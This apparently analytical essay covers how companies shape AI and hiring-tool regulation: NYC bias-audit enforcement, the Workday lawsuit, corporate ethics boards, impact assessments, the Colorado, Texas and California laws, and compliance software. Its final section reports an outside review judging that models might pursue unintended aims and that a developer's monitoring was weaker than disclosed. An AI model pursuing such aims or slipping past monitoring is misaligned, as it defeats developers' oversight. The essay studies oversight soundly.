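In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, called the DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 ineffective. The DCWP relied mainly on complaints and received very few. According to DLA Piper, 75 percent of the Comptroller's test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline never reached the DCWP. Two consultants, Timko and Schmidt, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one test caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. The bank's grievance procedure in *Meritor* had a similar flaw. The small number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that applicants had no grounds for complaint.

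The DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and whether companies had posted the results properly. The DCWP had not used its enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which was available to help.

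This is the closest parallel in New York to deference, with a regulator accepting audits after a superficial review, but it is not strong proof of deference. The 17 violations are only potential, and the DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread noncompliance and had limited resources. The review also covered only companies that had published something, so it can't show how many others should have published something.

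The DCWP agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part, including stronger reviews of audits. It declined to study why complaints were so rare or to create a process for finding violations without relying on complaints. Wright and colleagues had read the law as giving the agency no power to investigate proactively, but Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits, report that the law allows proactive enforcement.

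Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became DCWP commissioner in early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency now has more money and staff and a new research division, and that algorithmic decision-making is one of Levine's priorities. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. These changes make closer scrutiny of bias audits possible, but they do not show that it has begun. In August 2026, Cunningham and Witt still described tighter enforcement as possible if the DCWP acted on the Comptroller's recommendations.

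### Courts and *Mobley v. Workday*

No known court ruling has given weight to a bias audit, for or against an employer, so judicial deference to these audits is still a prediction. Judges may soon have more reason to consider them, because a Connecticut law that takes effect in October 2027 lets courts take anti-bias testing into account.

The most prominent lawsuit over hiring software is *Mobley v. Workday*, in a federal court in San Francisco. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in 2023. Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that he says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's tools and was rejected each time. Some rejections allegedly came within hours. The court dismissed the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but allowed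 the disparate impact claims to proceed.

In May 2025 the court let applicants aged 40 or over join a collective action on age discrimination, and more than 15,000 people have joined. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) called the standard for this preliminary step a "low bar", so the decision is weak evidence of who will win. In September 2026 the plaintiffs also asked the court to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability discrimination.

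Workday opposed that request on November 10 and asked the court to break up the age collective. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company argues that employers make the hiring decisions and that each one chooses which features to use and how to configure them. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age because the available data did not include it. The court will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

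An audit that met only the minimum requirements of Local Law 144 would not help with the age or disability claims, because it would not test for either kind of bias. It would be directly relevant to race and sex discrimination, since disparate impact cases depend on differences in selection rates. A court would be deferring to the audit if it accepted a ratio of 0.85, for example, without asking how many applicants the auditor had left out or whether the data came from the employer being sued. Workday's argument that every customer configures the software differently would be a good reason to question an audit that combined many customers' data.

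### Whether the audits are worth having

Local Law 144 has produced new information. Wright and colleagues credit it with creating a market for auditors and making some hiring tools more visible to the public. They also point out that no law requires employers to disclose the bias of human reviewers, so an applicant who avoids a tool with a poor impact ratio may be judged by a more biased person without knowing it. Published audits give outsiders much more to check than a grievance procedure does, and researchers could expose the problem of missing demographic data only because employers had published theirs.

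Critics fear that audits like these will turn the industry's own habits into the accepted standard of fairness. Employers and vendors already have a strong incentive to aim for 0.8, and a regulator or judge could come to treat that number as enough. It is not clear that this has happened. Connecticut's new law draws on New York's and requires notices, but it does not require bias audits.

The more immediate problem is that nobody can tell whether the law has reduced discrimination. If every large employer had to declare whether it uses hiring software and explain why it considers any tool exempt, researchers could at least separate employers that don't need an audit from those that may be avoiding one. A central public register, which the DCWP did not create, would also let them compare a tool's results from year to year.

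## AI ethics boards, impact assessments and laws that give them weight

New York's bias audits exist because a law requires them. Technology companies have also set up structures for AI ethics that no law required, including boards of outside experts. Some legislatures have since offered legal protection to companies that assess and manage the risks of their AI systems.

### Two boards of outside experts

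In March 2019 Google announced an eight-member council to advise it on difficult issues in AI, such as face recognition and fairness in machine learning. The council was to meet four times that year, and Google would publish a summary of the discussions. Google gave it no power to stop projects and no stated right to inspect them. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigrants. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it. The council never met, so nobody can say whether Google would have followed its advice.

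Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, set up a stronger board in 2018. Its members learned about some products before the public did and could publish their own reports, but they could only advise. In 2019 they reported that face recognition was not reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras, and Axon agreed not to sell it for that use. Giving up a product on a board's advice is more than symbolic, although Axon said it would keep researching the technology.

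In 2022 Axon's ethics board voted eight to four against even a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. Weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop such drones to stop school shootings. This was a much broader use than the one the board had rejected, and members had urged the company not to announce it. Nine of the twelve members resigned, and Axon paused the project.

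Axon later returned to face recognition. In December 2025 the Associated Press reported that police in Edmonton, Canada, were testing Axon body cameras that could recognize about 7,000 people on a watch list. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, said the test was early research, not a product launch. Barry Friedman, a law professor who had chaired the ethics board, objected that Axon was going ahead without enough public debate, testing or expert review. The test does not necessarily contradict the board's 2019 advice, which was based on the technology's accuracy at the time. But most of the people who gave that advice had left, and Axon could decide for itself whether the technology had improved enough.

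Critics say a company is "ethics washing" when it uses boards, principles or ethics staff to look responsible, and perhaps to head off regulation, without changing what it builds. Like "compliance theater", the term suggests a deliberate show. Selbst (2021), in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, gives an explanation that doesn't assume bad faith. Technology companies are organized to build products for profit, so ethics is at best a secondary aim, and people inside these companies reshape it to fit the profit aim.

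Selbst argues that AI ethics developed inside companies in almost the same steps that Edelman's theory describes. Investors pressed ethics staff to treat their work as a way of avoiding losses. Companies created checklists, ethics officers and boards, and recast moral questions about their effect on the world as technical problems that better design could solve. They then used these structures to gain legitimacy during a public backlash against the industry. The parallel is incomplete, because no statute started the process and no judge has deferred to the result. The parallel suggests that companies can managerialize a voluntary promise as well as a legal duty, but it doesn't show whether an ethics board would help a company in court.

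A weak board can still expose a dispute. The public learned from Axon's own advisers that the company had gone well beyond a plan they had voted down, and their resignations made the plan harder to pursue. A board can do this only if its members can speak publicly and do not depend on the company for their living. Employees risk more than outside advisers do. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's ethical AI team, both lost their jobs there in the winter of 2020–21, though Google maintained that Gebru had resigned.

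### What impact assessments can achieve

In an algorithmic impact assessment, the builder or user of a system documents its likely harms and the steps they have taken to address them. Selbst identifies two purposes. The first is to make developers think about harms early, while a design is still easy to change. The second is to inform regulators and the public about how companies decide what to do about harms, so that lawmakers can write better rules later.

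Both purposes depend on the companies' cooperation, because outsiders do not know what the developers tried, tested and rejected. A law on assessments therefore has to be flexible enough for companies to explain their own systems. But flexible wording lets them interpret the law in terms of cost and legal risk, so Selbst expects private impact assessments to go through the process Edelman describes. In the related field of social impact assessment, practitioners already report that companies tend to produce documents that barely meet regulators' minimum expectations.

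Environmental law offers a precedent in the National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in 1970 and requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects. Congress gave the law ambitious goals, but in 1980 the Supreme Court called it "essentially procedural". An agency can therefore proceed with a harmful project if it has properly studied the harm.

Even a careful assessment may measure the wrong thing. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021), Metcalf, Moss and colleagues studied the history of impact assessments and concluded that institutions construct "impacts" to evaluate harms. An impact may be easy for an organization to measure and still be far from what people experience. For example, an agency that uses software to decide who receives housing benefits might report an error rate of 2 percent. That figure would not show whether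 the errors delayed a few payments by a day or caused families to lose their homes.

Selbst still thinks assessments are worth requiring. He doubts they will soon make every company more careful, but regulators can learn from them without every company complying. Companies that build similar systems run into similar problems, so after a certain number of honest assessments, regulators learn less from each additional one. He also points out that empty structures spread because companies copy one another, and that good practice could spread the same way. If leading companies took assessments seriously and benefited, others might imitate them, and professionals might come to expect serious assessments from one another. Edelman also accepted that committed compliance staff can make symbolic structures more effective.

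This argument is plausible, but it depends on which companies write honest assessments. If only companies with little to hide write them, regulators will learn least about the most harmful systems, much as New York's published audits probably leave out the worst tools. A company that fears lawsuits may also omit the doubts and failed tests that regulators would learn the most from. Selbst admits it is hard to tell how often companies do more than the law requires.

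California's privacy rules will provide some evidence. They require businesses to write detailed risk assessments for high-risk uses of personal data, including some automated decisions, according to Legal 500's *AI Governance In (and Beyond) Privacy*. From April 2028, businesses must send the state privacy agency attestations and summary information about these assessments. The summaries will be less useful for Selbst's second purpose than full assessments, unless the agency also asks for the underlying documents.

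Selbst mainly proposes that the law set minimum outcomes and leave companies free to decide how to exceed them. Waldman's point about clear rules that require only paperwork supports this emphasis on outcomes, since a detailed list of questions would not prevent symbolic compliance. Selbst acknowledges that the more a law relies on fixed standards and close supervision, the more companies will aim to pass inspection rather than help solve the problem.

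### Colorado's presumption of reasonable care

Judges in Edelman's employment cases chose to treat a company's policies as evidence of compliance, whereas Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required them to do so. The signed text, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), required companies to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination in important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing. A court would presume that a company using an AI system for these decisions had taken reasonable care if it had followed the Act's specific requirements, including a risk management program, an annual impact assessment and notices to the people affected. Developers had a similar presumption, based mainly on the information they disclosed.

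Suppose a bank used software to score loan applications and the state attorney general sued, alleging that the software discriminated against Black applicants. If the bank showed its risk program, assessments and notices, the court would presume that it had taken reasonable care unless the attorney general produced evidence that it had not. Since a plaintiff normally has to prove a lack of care, the presumption might have affected the trial less than it affected companies' ideas of what counted as reasonable care. A compliance officer could have read the Act as a list of documents that would protect the bank.

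The presumption was weaker than the deference Edelman described. The attorney general could demand the assessments, examine them and try to rebut the presumption. Companies also had to check every year that each system was not causing discrimination, which is a duty about results. But an assessment had to cover only what the company reasonably knew or could find out, and one assessment could cover several comparable systems. The state's open records law did not apply to assessments the attorney general obtained, so researchers and rejected applicants could not have used that law to check them.

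The Act also gave companies a separate defense if they could show that they complied with a recognized risk management framework and had taken specified measures to find and correct violations, according to the official summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The best-known framework is from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. It describes how an organization should identify, measure and manage the risks of AI, but it does not specify how large a racial disparity is acceptable, so two companies could both follow it and reach very different results.

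Colorado never put this system into practice, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) confirmed in November in *A view from DC*. Lawmakers postponed the start from February to June 2026, and in April the AI company xAI challenged the Act in federal court. Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, reports that the court temporarily blocked enforcement on April 27. On May 14 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that takes effect on January 1, 2027, the same day the old Act is formally repealed. Colorado is therefore enforcing neither law in December 2026, and no judge has applied the presumption.

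The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), drops the general duty of care, the impact assessments and the presumption. Companies must tell people when software materially influences an important decision about them, explain its role if the decision goes against them, and let them correct wrong data. They must also offer human review where this is "commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the authority to overturn the decision, look at the underlying evidence and not simply default to the software's output. Complying with the new law is no defense to a violation of any other law. A judge in a discrimination case could still be impressed by a company's notices and review procedure, but the legislature has not instructed judges to give them weight.

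Levi and Ghaemmaghami (2026), in *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, attribute the change to complaints from industry and the federal government that the 2024 Act was too prescriptive. Industry's complaints suggest that companies do not always welcome laws they can satisfy with paperwork. Paperwork costs money, and the 2024 Act also required companies to report any discrimination they discovered to the attorney general within 90 days. Like a published bias audit, such a report could expose the company that wrote it.

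Human review could become a symbolic structure if reviewers approve almost everything, and the state has limited means to check whether they do. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the law's first budget year, assuming the department would need four-tenths of one employee. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and in many cases must first give the company 60 days to correct a violation. Starting in 2028, the department must report how many cases it has brought and how many companies failed to correct violations in time.

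Businesses are also trying to influence how the state interprets the law. The attorney general proposed rules in October on when software "materially influences" a decision. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, asked for a narrower presumption about this and at least twelve months to comply. The department had already said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw objected that this statement was not binding. This is open lobbying over a definition, as in New York, rather than the gradual process Edelman described.

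### Texas's defense for companies that find their own violations

Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026, has a defense that resembles Colorado's. A company can use it if it follows NIST's framework and discovered the violation through an internal review, or if it found the violation through testing, outside feedback or state agencies' guidelines. Following the framework alone is not enough, although people often describe the defense that way.

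This gives companies a reason to look for problems, which a defense based on paperwork alone would not. The weakness is in what counts as a violation. Texas forbids companies to develop or use AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and a disparate impact alone does not prove intent. Edelman and colleagues found that deference was more common in cases about intent. If that pattern carries over, a documented review process could both support a Texas company's defense and make intent seem unlikely. No known ruling has tested this.

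### Software as proof of compliance

Companies may soon leave much of this work to AI. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a working paper from the Institute for Law and AI, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) expect future AI systems to test models, write transparency reports, watch for safety incidents and notify regulators. They hope this will make regulation much cheaper. To show how slow assessments can be, they cite a government estimate that the average federal environmental impact statement took 1,675 days.

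They suggest that regulators could approve certain compliance software and treat its proper use as evidence that a company is following the law. The mildest reward would be fewer or less intrusive inspections. A stronger one would be a rebuttable presumption of compliance while the company used the software. The strongest would make proper use conclusive evidence of reasonable care, so that nobody could sue the company for negligence. This would go further than the courts in Edelman's study did, because even a judge who suspected that the software had failed could not act on the suspicion.

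O'Keefe and Frazier attach conditions that partly address this concern. A company would lose protection if it manipulated the software or gave it incomplete or misleading information. Regulators would need to be confident that the software achieved the desired safety results in real use, and ideally several vendors would compete to supply it. A separate proposal in the paper, which shows how regulators might measure accuracy, would delay a rule on dangerous AI models until software could identify the models covered with false positive and false negative rates of at most 1 percent. If 100 of 1,000 models were covered, software at that limit would miss one of them and wrongly flag nine others.

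Judges accepted grievance procedures without requiring such a test. If regulators checked the software against results, and kept checking as companies learned what the software looked for, its use would be much better evidence of compliance than a written policy. But regulators have often failed to do this kind of checking, as New York's agency did with bias audits. Software also handles some duties better than others, so an approved AI system could narrow the law to the duties it handles well, as Waldman's privacy vendors did, but with legal backing.

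### Safety frameworks that developers write for themselves

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, gives companies an even more direct role in deciding what the law requires. It covers developers of the most powerful AI models, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Each of these larger developers must write, publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone kill more than 50 people. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties per violation.

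Edelman described companies shaping the law gradually. Under SB 53, the developer writes much of its own standard from the start, and the state can punish it for not meeting that standard. This gives developers a reason to promise little. A company that commits to two weeks of outside testing before every release can be caught breaking that commitment, while one that promises "appropriate testing" probably cannot. Developers can also change their frameworks if they publish the new version and their reasons.

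SB 53 has some protections against empty promises. Developers must address a list of required topics, report serious safety incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The law also protects employees who report dangers, so regulators do not have to rely only on management. Publication lets outsiders compare developers' commitments. The law does not make a framework a defense in other lawsuits. A judge in a negligence case might still treat one as evidence of reasonable care, as judges came to treat harassment policies, though this is only a prediction so far.

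Outside review can add scrutiny to a developer's claims about risk. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. Misalignment here means that Anthropic's models might pursue aims their developers did not intend. In *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

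If a model's risk is low because its capabilities are limited, the risk could rise with the next model even if every policy and safeguard stays in place. METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of the report, which led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The assessors of Google's privacy program, by contrast, largely accepted the company's own description of its controls. SB 53 does not require developers to submit to a review like METR's, and a judge who read only the public report would not have seen the withheld examples.
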